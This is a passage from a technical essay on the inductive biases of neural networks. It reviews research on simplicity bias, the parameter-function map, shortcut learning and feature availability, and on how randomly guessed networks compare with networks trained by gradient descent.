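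Longer training made this worse. With a light penalty on large weights in the linear classifier, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between passes 64 and 256. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. The network still contained the information about the photographs, but the features for the digits had grown larger than those for the photographs. Tsoy and Konstantinov had started the network at a thirty-second of the usual scale to match their theory. When they repeated the experiment at the usual scale, the network again relied mainly on the digits. No theorem covers a network of this depth, so the experiment can't show that early alignment was the cause.

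## The view that the architecture picks the boundary

Early alignment requires very small starting weights, but networks also find useful boundaries from ordinary starting weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) point out in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that networks do so under many variants of gradient descent, and even under methods that use no gradients. The paper concludes that the search procedure is not the fundamental reason why networks do well on new inputs. If most settings of a network's weights already compute simple functions, almost any search that stops at a solution with zero training error will stop at a simple one. The volume hypothesis is the corresponding claim that solutions that generalise well fill most of the region of weight space where training error is zero.

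### From weights to functions

Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. Many settings can give the same function. For example, doubling both weights of the single neuron changes no label. A function's probability, P(f), is how often it comes up when we draw the weights at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. Measuring it involves no training or training labels.

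We can count functions if we treat two of them as the same whenever they agree on a fixed list of inputs. For the single neuron from the three-point example, we use the inputs (1, 4), (−2, −6) and (1, −1). If both weights come from the same bell curve, every direction of the weight arrow is equally likely, so a function's probability is the fraction of directions that produce it.

| (1, 4) | (−2, −6) | (1, −1) | Weight directions | Probability |
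|---|---|---|---|---|
| plus | minus | minus | 45° to 161.6° | 32.4% |
| plus | minus | plus | −14° to 45° | 16.4% |
| plus | plus | minus | 161.6° to 166° | 1.2% |

Reversing all the labels in each row gives another function with the same probability, which brings the total to 100 per cent. No direction gives all three inputs the same label.

A neuron with a bias term and two inputs that are each 0 or 1 can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of those inputs. In the comments on the online explainer *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a reader calculated how likely some of these functions are when the weights and bias are drawn uniformly from the same interval around zero. "Always plus" has probability 13/48, "plus if at least one input is 1" has 2/48, and "plus only if both inputs are 1" has 1/48. "Always minus" must be as common as "always plus", so more than half of these random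 neurons ignore their inputs.

### Why frequent functions have short descriptions

Valle Pérez and colleagues connect this kind of preference to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. No program can calculate this length in general, so they use an approximation, K(f). Their bound is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

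The reasoning behind it comes from coding theory. Anyone who knows the network can work out how common each function is and give the common ones short codewords. A function that comes up once in 1,000 draws needs a codeword of about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Those 10 bits and a description of the network fully describe the function, and the network's description is the same for all functions. A function without a short description therefore can't be common.

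A function with a short description can still be rare, so the reverse does not follow. Nor does the bound prove that the probabilities differ at all, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. It applies only if the network is much easier to describe than a typical function, many weight settings produce each function, and the map from weights to functions is nonlinear and does not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs. They consider the condition on pseudorandom outputs perhaps the least understood.

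To test whether the probabilities differ, they used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. This gives 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew up to 10 billion weight settings and measured each function's complexity by how much Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method, shortened the list of its 128 labels. All the common functions had low complexity. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function should come up about once in 89 draws. The formula implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws can reveal only about ten of those, so the rest is extrapolation.

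### Training as a choice among random draws

In Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, P(f) serves as a Bayesian prior, the probability of a function before any training data arrive. The training set S rules out every function that gets a training label wrong, and the remaining functions keep their relative probabilities:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

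Here P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit the training points. Guess-and-check draws weights at random until a draw fits all the points, so it returns functions with exactly these probabilities. Mingard and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of training points, returns functions with similar probabilities, apart from smaller differences that depend on the settings.

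In the example, the points (1, 4) and (−2, −6) leave only the first two rows of the table, whose probabilities add up to 48.8 per cent. Dividing each row's probability by this total gives a random zero-error neuron a 34 per cent chance of labelling (1, −1) plus and a 66 per cent chance of labelling it minus. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, instead of from a bell curve, lowers the chance of plus from 34 to 32 per cent. Gradient descent starting from zero weights labels the point minus every time.

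A majority vote of all the zero-error neurons gives the same answer on every input as the neuron at the midpoint of the arc. For two training points, the midpoint is at 74 degrees and gradient descent converges to 76, so the two methods give almost the same result. With the third point added, the midpoint is at 15 degrees and gradient descent converges to 0, so the two neurons disagree on about 9 per cent of the plane.

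The difference comes from how far away the points are. Moving the third point out to (10, −10) doesn't change the arc, because the sign of a score doesn't depend on distance. But it moves the limit of gradient descent from 0 to 33 degrees, because the shortest weight vector that meets the conditions is now (0.28, 0.18). Random draws depend only on which weights fit the points, while gradient descent also depends on how narrowly they fit.

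The single neuron is not biased toward short rules. The first-coordinate rule is one direction on the circle, and a random draw is no more likely to land near it than near any slanted rule. The argument that the architecture picks the boundary therefore relies on larger networks, where some functions take up far more of weight space than others.

### What happens when the prior changes

ReLU networks prefer simple functions and generalise well, but this doesn't show that the preference causes the generalisation. A better test would weaken the preference and change nothing else. Changing the spread of a ReLU network's random weights barely changes its prior, so *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses tanh instead, a smooth function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. In a tanh network, a larger spread σ of the random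 weights weakens the preference for simple functions.

Their networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and again took seven inputs of 0 or 1. For each target function, they trained the network on the correct labels of 64 of the 128 inputs, stopped when it made no training errors, and counted its mistakes on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts. As a baseline, they considered a learner that picks uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training labels. This learner does no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs.

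On simple targets, networks with σ = 8 made significantly more mistakes than networks with σ = 1, and on very complex targets both did badly. The most common function found at σ = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the functions found at σ = 8 were typically more complex. In one run with 100 training labels, the solutions in 10,000 samples at σ = 1 all had a complexity of about 70 or less, and those in 10,000 samples at σ = 8 all had a complexity of about 70 or more. A constant function has a complexity of 7 on this scale.

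Mingard and colleagues explain the contrast by counting functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. Mingard and colleagues found almost this distribution at σ = 1.

If the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker, complex functions become more likely in total than simple ones. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20, since 2^(0.2 × 100) is about a million. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so any particular one of the simplest functions would come up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

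The experiment has a confound because the random draw that defines the prior also supplies the starting weights for training. Raising σ therefore changes both the prior and where gradient descent begins. Someone who thinks that training picks the boundary would also expect the starting point to affect it.

A further test by Mingard and colleagues partly answers this. They measured the prior without any training and multiplied it by a factor based on how well the best functions at each level of complexity match the target. The product predicted the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ. Anyone who thinks training alone picks the boundary would need to explain why a calculation that leaves out training works this well.

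They also found that image classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs made more errors with a larger σ or more layers, though those networks were too large for the same prediction. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks with so many weights generalise at all. They accept that gradient descent can add useful biases and probably lets networks learn features, which may help explain why these networks outperform other methods on large data sets.

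### The components that set the preferred complexity

The change from ReLU to tanh mattered because not all neural networks favor simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift* by drawing random weights for many architectures and evaluating each network on a regular grid of inputs between −1 and 1. They measured how rapidly the output varied across the grid, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

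Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or a bell-shaped activation function, complexity rose sharply as depth and weight size increased. A single neuron illustrates the effect of weight size. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten but leaves the kink in place. The same change makes a tanh neuron switch almost abruptly from −1 to 1 and a sine neuron oscillate ten times as fast.

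Other components also shift the preference:

- residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, keep complexity low at any depth;
- layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed mean and spread, almost removes the effect of weight size;
- multiplying internal signals with one another raises complexity, even with ReLU;
- the number of neurons per layer has no effect.

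So adding neurons allows a network to represent more boundaries without making the complicated ones more common in random draws.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and fast variation. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it useless in practice. A preference for complexity can help with some targets, such as arithmetic with remainders. So whether an architecture's preference helps depends on the target, and an architecture that suits photographs may be wrong for a few points labelled by a rule a person has in mind.

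### A simple pattern that random networks rarely produce

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with plus labels at 0, 2 and 4 and minus labels at 1, 3 and 5. A person would probably expect plus at 6 and minus at 7. The rule that labels alternate is very short, but a ReLU network is unlikely to follow it past 5.

*Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks* (Holmes, 2023) explains why for networks with one input and one hidden ReLU layer. The score of such a network is a line with bends. A hidden neuron that computes φ(vx + b) contributes one bend, at x = −b/v. If v and b are drawn uniformly from the same interval centered on zero, half of the bends fall between −1 and 1 on average, and beyond that range their density falls as 1/x². A network with 100 hidden neurons would average about 50 bends between −1 and 1, but fewer than one at distances of 10 to 11 from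 zero.

By contrast, a regular sawtooth that repeats every unit and bends twice per repetition needs four bends at distances between 10 and 11 from zero, two on each side. A random network would need about 880 neurons to have four bends there on average. About 440 of its bends would then fall between −1 and 1, where the sawtooth needs only a few, and the slopes would still have to alternate correctly. The score of any such network is a straight line beyond its outermost bend, so the label can change at most once more.

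The sawtooth shows that a short description is not enough to make a function common. This is consistent with the bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues, which limits only how common a complex function can be. For Holmes, a geometric notion of simplicity, such as having few bends or bends that are close together, may describe the preference better.

Even the geometric preference depends on the shape of the weights' distribution, though not on the width of the interval they are drawn from. If the 100 incoming weights are instead drawn together from inside a ball, the expected number of bends between −1 and 1 falls from 50 to about 8. Holmes used no training data, but expects similar results for networks with many more neurons than the data require.

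### One training image and two simple functions

Depth can also decide between two rules that are both short. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce a single input image, a handwritten 7. Both "copy the input" and "always output this 7" fit this example perfectly. The task is regression rather than classification, but it has the same ambiguity as the two labelled points.

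Convolutional networks with up to about five layers learned to copy their input, even pictures of clothes and artificial patterns, with small faults at the edges. The paper's abstract puts the limit at ten layers. Networks with 20 layers produced the training image, a 7, whatever the input was. Networks of intermediate depth traced the edges of the input. Zhang and colleagues found the same sequence when they repeated the training and when they used a 3 or a 0 as the training image.

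Fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the numbers from the layer before, never learned to copy their input when trained on one image. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a network with a single layer and no activation function, gradient descent changes the weights only along the training image, so any part of a new input at right angles to that image still passes through the random starting weights and comes out as noise. Deeper fully connected networks tended to output a 7 whatever the input. After training on 60,000 digits, fully connected networks could copy digits but not other patterns, whereas 20-layer convolutional networks could copy both.

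The results for linear networks show that the range of functions a network can represent doesn't explain these differences. A stack of linear layers can represent the same functions as a single layer, provided none is too narrow. Yet the single layer produced noise, while the deeper networks tended towards a constant function. Extra layers change how weight space is divided among the functions and how gradient descent moves through that space. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the change in how gradient descent moves.

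Untrained convolutional networks provide some support for the view that the architecture picks the boundary. Each random layer blurs the image, and after about eight layers its shape is no longer visible. A deep network's output therefore depends little on its input even before training, which makes a constant function easier to reach. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of weight space the constant function or the identity function occupies, and changing the optimiser or the starting weights also produced very different outputs.

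### Whether description length is the right measure

Researchers in singular learning theory, which studies models where many weight settings give the same function, object to explaining the preference by description length. The link between a short description and a high probability under Bayes' rule is established for regular models, where different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights has a first-order effect on those predictions. Neural networks are not regular. For example, if a hidden neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the score.

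A network with one input and one linear hidden neuron shows the effect. Its score is a·v·x, so its slope is the product a·v. If a and v are uniform between −1 and 1, the slope is within 0.01 of zero in 5.6 per cent of draws and within 0.01 of one half in only 0.7 per cent. "The score is always zero" and "the score is half the input" are both very short descriptions, but slopes near zero take up eight times as much of weight space. A slope near zero only requires one of the two weights to be small, while a slope near one half requires suitable values for both. On the singular-learning account, this freedom in the weights determines which functions are common, and the most common functions need not have the shortest descriptions.

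The closest thing to a reply concerns a different complaint. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* called the term "Kolmogorov complexity" misleading because the measures researchers actually use detect only some kinds of regularity. Mingard, evidently replying himself, agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure. He said the term came in only through the bound, which describes the relationship quite accurately for several measures of complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise found that common functions had short Boolean formulas and outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. They leave open which measure best captures regularity in the real world.

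This supports the correlation between frequency and simplicity but does not explain it, so it does not answer the singular-learning objection. It also does not explain the choice between the first-coordinate and second-coordinate rules, because the bound gives equally short rules the same maximum probability.

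## The view that the easiest feature in the examples picks the boundary

"The sign of the first coordinate" and "the sign of the second coordinate" are equally short rules, and a random draw of weights favours neither. The difference between them in the two-point example is that the inputs' second coordinates are larger in size. Some researchers therefore look for the explanation in the features, the properties of an input that a network could use to predict its label. They argue that when several features predict the label, the network relies on the one that is largest in scale or easiest to extract.

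Such a feature is called a shortcut if it works on the training points but fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Image classifiers often rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape, so a classifier might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkly.

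### Changing the units

The earlier change of units, which divided the second coordinate of every point by four, moved the single neuron's limiting direction from 76 to 45 degrees. The boundary moved by more than the difference between these angles because the axes changed too. In the original units, the new boundary is x₁ + x₂/4 = 0, which corresponds to a direction of 14 degrees.

More generally, we can multiply every second coordinate by a positive number c. The points become (1, 4c) and (−2, −6c), and the shortest permitted weight vector points along (1, 4c) for every c. In the original units, its boundary is

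x₁ + 4c²x₂ = 0.

The factor c enters twice because a larger feature makes its weight grow faster during training, and that larger weight then multiplies a larger number. At c = 1/2 the input (1, −1) lies exactly on the boundary. The neuron labels it plus for any smaller c and minus for any larger c. Changing only the units can produce almost exactly either rule. With c = 10 the neuron is within 0.2 degrees of the second-coordinate rule, and with c = 1/10 it is within 2.3 degrees of the first-coordinate rule.

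Adding the third training point, (1, −1) with label plus, removes this dependence. The conditions from the two plus points again force w₁ ≥ 1 for every c, so the limit is (1, 0) in all units. Here scale affects the limiting boundary only while both rules fit the training points.

### One simple feature among many complex ones

Features can also differ in shape. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which every coordinate predicts the label perfectly but some are harder to use. In a linear coordinate, the plus points lie between 0.1 and 1 and the minus points between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a "slab" coordinate, the labels alternate between separate bands, so five bands require four thresholds and seven require six. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces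 a classifier needs to make the best use of it.

Their main data set had one linear coordinate and 49 coordinates with five bands each. They rotated the data at random so no feature lined up with a single input number. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced one feature's value in each test point with a value drawn at random from the whole data set, which broke the link between that feature and the label. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

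Scrambling the linear feature reduced this measure to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 complex features left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the distribution of the scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, as did a network with 2,000 hidden neurons trained on 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained on the same number of points without the linear feature reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn. The preferred feature did not have to be linear. When Shah and colleagues combined one five-band coordinate with many seven-band coordinates, the networks used only the five-band one.

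They found the same pattern in pictures that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly from the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent with only the photographs.

A preference for large margins can't explain these results, since a classifier that combined all the features would have a much larger margin than one that used only the linear feature. The early phase of training suggests a better explanation. Suppose the training points are (1, 1) and (1, −1), labeled plus, and (−1, 0), labeled minus. The first coordinate is the linear feature, and the second is a band feature, with minus in the middle band and plus on either side. If a ReLU neuron is active on both plus points, they push its weights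 along (2, 0), because their second coordinates cancel. The band feature therefore contributes nothing to this push, even though it predicts the label as well as the linear feature does.

Shah and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks on data with one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network classifies almost all new points correctly, and its weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on the band coordinate by a factor that grows roughly like the square root of the number of coordinates. This holds even if the gap between the labels is much narrower along the linear coordinate than along the band coordinate. But the proof assumes fixed outgoing weights and the hinge loss. That loss is zero once every training point scores at least 1 on the correct side, so the theorem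 doesn't cover a late phase in which the margin keeps rising.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result. If a straight boundary separates the labels along one direction, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on that direction, however many complex features the inputs contain. The paper also reports that networks trained on real images depended on only a few directions in the input.

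### How much accuracy a network gives up

If all features predict the label perfectly, a classifier can rely on the simplest one without losing accuracy on new points from the same source. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature less predictive. They moved the linear coordinate of a tenth of the points to between −0.1 and 0.1, where it does not predict the label, so a classifier using only this coordinate could be right at most 95 per cent of the time. The other coordinates had seven bands each and still predicted every label.

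Networks with one or two hidden layers scored 94 to 95 per cent on test points, and scrambling the noisy linear feature reduced this to chance. A search over step sizes and other training settings didn't help. The networks scored 98.4 to 99.9 per cent on the training points, so they must have fitted most of the uninformative points in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

Hermann and colleagues separately varied a feature's predictivity, which is the probability that its sign matches the label, and its availability, which is how easy it is to use. They changed availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies a feature by a constant before it enters the input. Nesting passes the feature through random layers that a network must undo to recover it. Each of the 3,200 training points was a list of 100 numbers that mixed a "core" feature, with a predictivity of 0.9, and a "shortcut" feature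 that was at most equally predictive but more available.

They measured reliance on the shortcut by testing each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. Reliance is 1 if the network's labels follow the shortcut alone, −1 if they follow the core feature alone, and 0 if both count equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier, which also uses the shortcut somewhat.

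Hermann and colleagues found that when two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and is amplified 64 times relative to the core feature. From the paper's formula for the data, we can calculate that the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is right about 91 per cent of the time. A network that used only the shortcut would be right 85 per cent of the time, about 6 percentage points less.

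A positive bias does not always mean that the network uses the shortcut more than the core feature. In one example the bias was 0.53. If both features are equally predictive, the optimal reliance is 0, so the network's reliance is 0.53 and it clearly uses the shortcut more. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal reliance is about −0.67, and the same bias would mean that the network uses the two features almost equally.

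The bias grew with network depth. Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks, which behave approximately like a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. They found that a linear network of this kind has no availability bias, whereas a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and average size. For equally predictive features, this is always the more available one. The proof needs several approximations, and the difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure they use. The proof supports the direction of the bias but gives little information about its strength.

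### Why units matter for two points but not for thousands

The linear networks in these experiments were also nearly unbiased, although changing the units in the two-point example moved a linear neuron's boundary a long way. The results differ because the training points here leave much less choice of boundary. Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 noisy points with squared error as the loss. The two classes overlap, and one linear combination of the two features gives the smallest loss. If a feature shrinks to a quarter of its size, a weight four times as large gives exactly the same scores, so the best classifier assigns the same labels as before.

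With two training points there is no single best classifier. Gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that fits the points. A feature a quarter as large needs a weight four times as large to have the same effect, which makes the vector longer. So a feature's scale matters even for a linear model when the points are few. A ReLU network can fit thousands of points in many different ways, so scale can probably matter there too.

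### Availability in pictures

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features, and trained ResNet-18 on the images. The larger the circle was, the more the network relied on its colour. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even if it was the less predictive feature.

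They also used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. They fixed the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. The network relied more on the bird when the bird was enlarged, or when the background was partly removed or turned grey. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, responded to such changes too.

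### Three combinations and a test on the fourth

The experiments so far ask which feature a network uses. Dasgupta and colleagues also asked whether it uses one feature or several. Their illustration has objects that are green or purple and round or diamond-shaped. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The test object is always a green circle, which the learner has never seen. There are three training conditions:

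- In the cue-conflict condition, the learner sees green diamonds and purple circles, so colour and shape predict the name equally well.
- In the zero-shot condition, it sees green and purple diamonds but no circles.
- In the partial-exposure condition, it sees green diamonds, purple diamonds and purple circles, which are three of the four combinations.

Accuracy above or below one half in the cue-conflict condition shows that the learner prefers one feature. The drop in accuracy from the zero-shot to the partial-exposure condition shows how much the learner relies on similarity to examples. The purple circles fit the colour rule, so a learner that follows the rule should do equally well in both conditions. But a learner that relies on similarity gets conflicting evidence, because the green circle shares its colour with a "dax" and its shape with a "fep".

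The three training points used in earlier sections have the layout of the partial-exposure condition, with one point in each quadrant except the upper left. The single neuron's limiting rule labels that whole quadrant minus, as the first-coordinate rule requires. The two-layer ReLU network, whose boundary has an arm at 153 degrees, labels about 70 per cent of the quadrant plus. By this test, the neuron generalises from a rule and the network mostly does not.

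Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar contrast on clusters of points in the plane. A linear model did equally well in the zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions. A small neural network did worse with partial exposure than in the zero-shot condition, and the drop was larger for a wider network. Neither coordinate was easier to learn in this experiment, so availability can't explain the drop.

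In another test, the network had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was whether the word "film" appeared. In the cue-conflict condition, accuracy on the held-out combination was only 19.7 per cent, so the network mostly relied on the word. Accuracy was 84 per cent in the zero-shot condition but only 30.1 per cent with partial exposure, even though the extra reviews fitted the correct rule.

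The same happened with photographs of faces. A network trained to recognise men labelled blond men correctly 75 per cent of the time when the training set contained no blond people. Adding blond women reduced this to 60 per cent. Across six pairs of attributes, the drop was larger when the irrelevant attribute was easier to learn, but the trend predicted some drop even if both attributes were equally easy. The results support the view that easier features influence the boundary more, and also show that a network can use two features when one would be enough.

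### Whether the preference helps

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested where a preference for simple functions helps. They replaced the ReLU activation function, which each hidden neuron applies to its input, with a curve of about 50 adjustable points. They tuned the curve so that freshly initialised networks did well on held-out data, then froze it and trained new networks with it.

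For standard image classification, this brought almost no improvement. When the search started from a ReLU, the curve stayed close to it and came to resemble the GeLU, a smoothed ReLU that many networks already use. Elsewhere the tuned curves helped, and they did so by making more complex functions easier to learn:

- When networks had to predict the class of an image as a number instead of choosing a category, the tuned curves gave clearly better accuracy.
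- On 16 data sets in the form of tables, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the tuned curves closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied from one data set to another.
- On addition with remainders, networks with tuned curves learned about ten times as fast as ReLU networks.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measured simplicity by following a network's output along straight lines between data points and fitting polynomials to it. The output counts as simple if low-degree terms describe it well. Among image classifiers trained with different settings, simpler functions had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Penalising high-degree terms during training improved results on images, text and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. This improvement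 is stronger evidence than the correlation because the penalty directly changes how simple the learned function is.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the tuning method to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. On small algorithmic tasks, the tuned transformers learned faster and varied less between random starts. Addition and nested arithmetic, for example, took a third to a half of the usual training time. But most of these gains did not carry over to other tasks, where many tuned transformers did worse than a standard one. The gains on ordinary language and computer code were small but transferred better.

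### Defining "easy" before training

The explanation is circular if "easy" just means "the feature that networks end up using". Hermann and colleagues come close to this when they define availability in general as whatever makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity justifies. Their experiments avoid the problem because the researchers set amplification and nesting before training. The predicted bias could therefore have failed to appear, and in linear networks it was largely absent. Shah and colleagues likewise fixed the number of linear pieces in advance.

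It is harder to measure how easy a feature is independently of the networks' choices when the images are natural. Hermann and colleagues first inferred that the Waterbirds backgrounds were more available from the networks' overreliance on them, which is circular. They later tested this independently by changing bird size and background. Dasgupta and colleagues measured ease of learning from the answers of trained networks, so their measure can't explain those answers, but it did help predict how much accuracy dropped in a different training condition. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) objects that many earlier measures work only on carefully controlled data sets, and proposes one based on frequencies instead.

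The definitions also don't form a single scale of ease. Amplification concerns a feature's size, the number of linear pieces concerns its shape, and neither study offers a way to weigh one against the other. Shah and colleagues prove that the network uses a linear feature even if its gap is much narrower, but only when the competing feature is one kind of band feature. If a large feature has many bands and a linear one is small, the definitions alone don't predict which the network will use.

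A more basic difficulty is that the easiest feature can change while the data stay the same. In the 2025 study, Teney and colleagues trained fully connected networks on collages of a digit and a photograph, each of which predicted the label. With ReLUs, the networks relied on the digits, and their accuracy on photographs alone was no better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. An activation function tuned for either the photographs or the digits shifted the networks towards that feature.

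So availability depends on the match between the inputs and the architecture, not on the inputs alone. But Teney and colleagues tuned each curve with validation images in which only the desired part predicted the label, so the choice of feature came from outside the ambiguous training set. The shift was also incomplete, because networks that trained for long enough went back to relying mainly on the digits.

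## Whether a randomly drawn network gives the same boundary as a trained one

Changing the activation function changed which feature a network used, but those experiments trained every network with gradient descent, so they can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. Guess-and-check finds weights by random draws alone, so comparing its boundaries with those from gradient descent can separate the two effects. If the boundaries are the same, the training procedure adds little to the architecture's existing bias.

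### What guessing costs

The average number of draws is one divided by the probability that a single draw fits. For the single neuron, this is about 2 draws with the two original training points and 6 with all three. We can also calculate it for a two-layer ReLU network with very many hidden neurons, no bias terms and bell-curve weights. The network's scores at any fixed inputs then follow a joint bell curve, and the correlation between the scores at two inputs an angle θ apart is

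(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

A random network's scores at (1, 4) and (−2, −6) are almost uncorrelated, so one draw in 4 fits both points. Only one draw in 12 fits both and also labels (1, −1) plus. If each label were an independent coin toss, the share would be one in 8. It is lower because random networks tend to give (1, −1) and (−2, −6) the same label.

Random guessing with two possible labels gets all n points right, on average, once in 2ⁿ attempts. That is once in 65,536 attempts for 16 points and once in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten labels and 30 points, it is once in 10³⁰. Randomly drawn networks can succeed more often when the labels follow a pattern the architecture tends to produce, but the number of attempts needed still grows too fast for guess-and-check to handle more than a few dozen points.

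The odds of drawing the target function also affect how well guess-and-check generalises. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the argument. If one draw produces the target function with probability p, guess-and-check stops after at most 1/p draws on average, because the target function always fits the training points. It therefore behaves like a learner choosing among about 1/p functions, which needs a number of training points roughly proportional to ln(1/p). A target that comes up once in a million draws would need only about twice as many points as one that comes up once in a thousand.

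### The first comparison with gradient descent

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested guess-and-check on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They showed that such a network can fit all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training set didn't guarantee success on new images. Yet they found that the guessed networks' test accuracy was comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

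Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses. Enlarging the weights of a network that already classifies the training points correctly lowers its loss, so they first scaled each layer to a fixed size. They acknowledge that gradient descent would do much better if the losses weren't matched, because most randomly drawn networks have higher losses.

Matching the loss matters because, at a fixed weight size, a low loss requires a large margin. The single neurons that fit all three training points have directions spanning 59 degrees. Those with a margin of at least 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, lie between −3 and 11 degrees, close to the direction gradient descent converges to, 0 degrees. So selecting random neurons by loss already brings them close to the trained one. The matched comparison tests whether gradient descent does anything beyond lowering the loss, but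 not whether an ordinary random draw resembles a trained network.

### The same experiment with different starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and compared average test accuracy over all fitted networks. In their main test, they used each method to collect 2,000 LeNet networks fitted to 16 images, eight each of the digits 0 and 7. When the weights started between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, the trained networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and the guessed networks 82.8 per cent. With better-scaled starting weights, such as the standard He initialisation, the trained networks reached 96.3 per cent, while the guessed ones stayed about the same.

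The scale of the weights affects gradient descent but not guess-and-check. When the starting weights are large, training practically stops as soon as the last training image is on the correct side of the boundary, which leaves a small margin. The single neuron that started from weights (5, 0) was stuck for the same reason.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from 500 guessed networks that already fitted the 16 images. Further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5 to 95 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that gradient descent does more than fit the training images, because these networks had no training errors left to correct. After one pass through the training images, trained networks had losses similar to those of guessed networks but were more accurate at matched losses, so lower loss alone doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

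The architecture still accounts for a large part of the result. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so random networks that fit 16 images achieve about 70 per cent of the improvement over guessing that trained networks do. Teney and colleagues reproduced the results of Chiang and colleagues with squared error in place of the original loss, but could not reproduce them with their network that is not biased towards either slow or fast variation.

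### Wider and deeper networks

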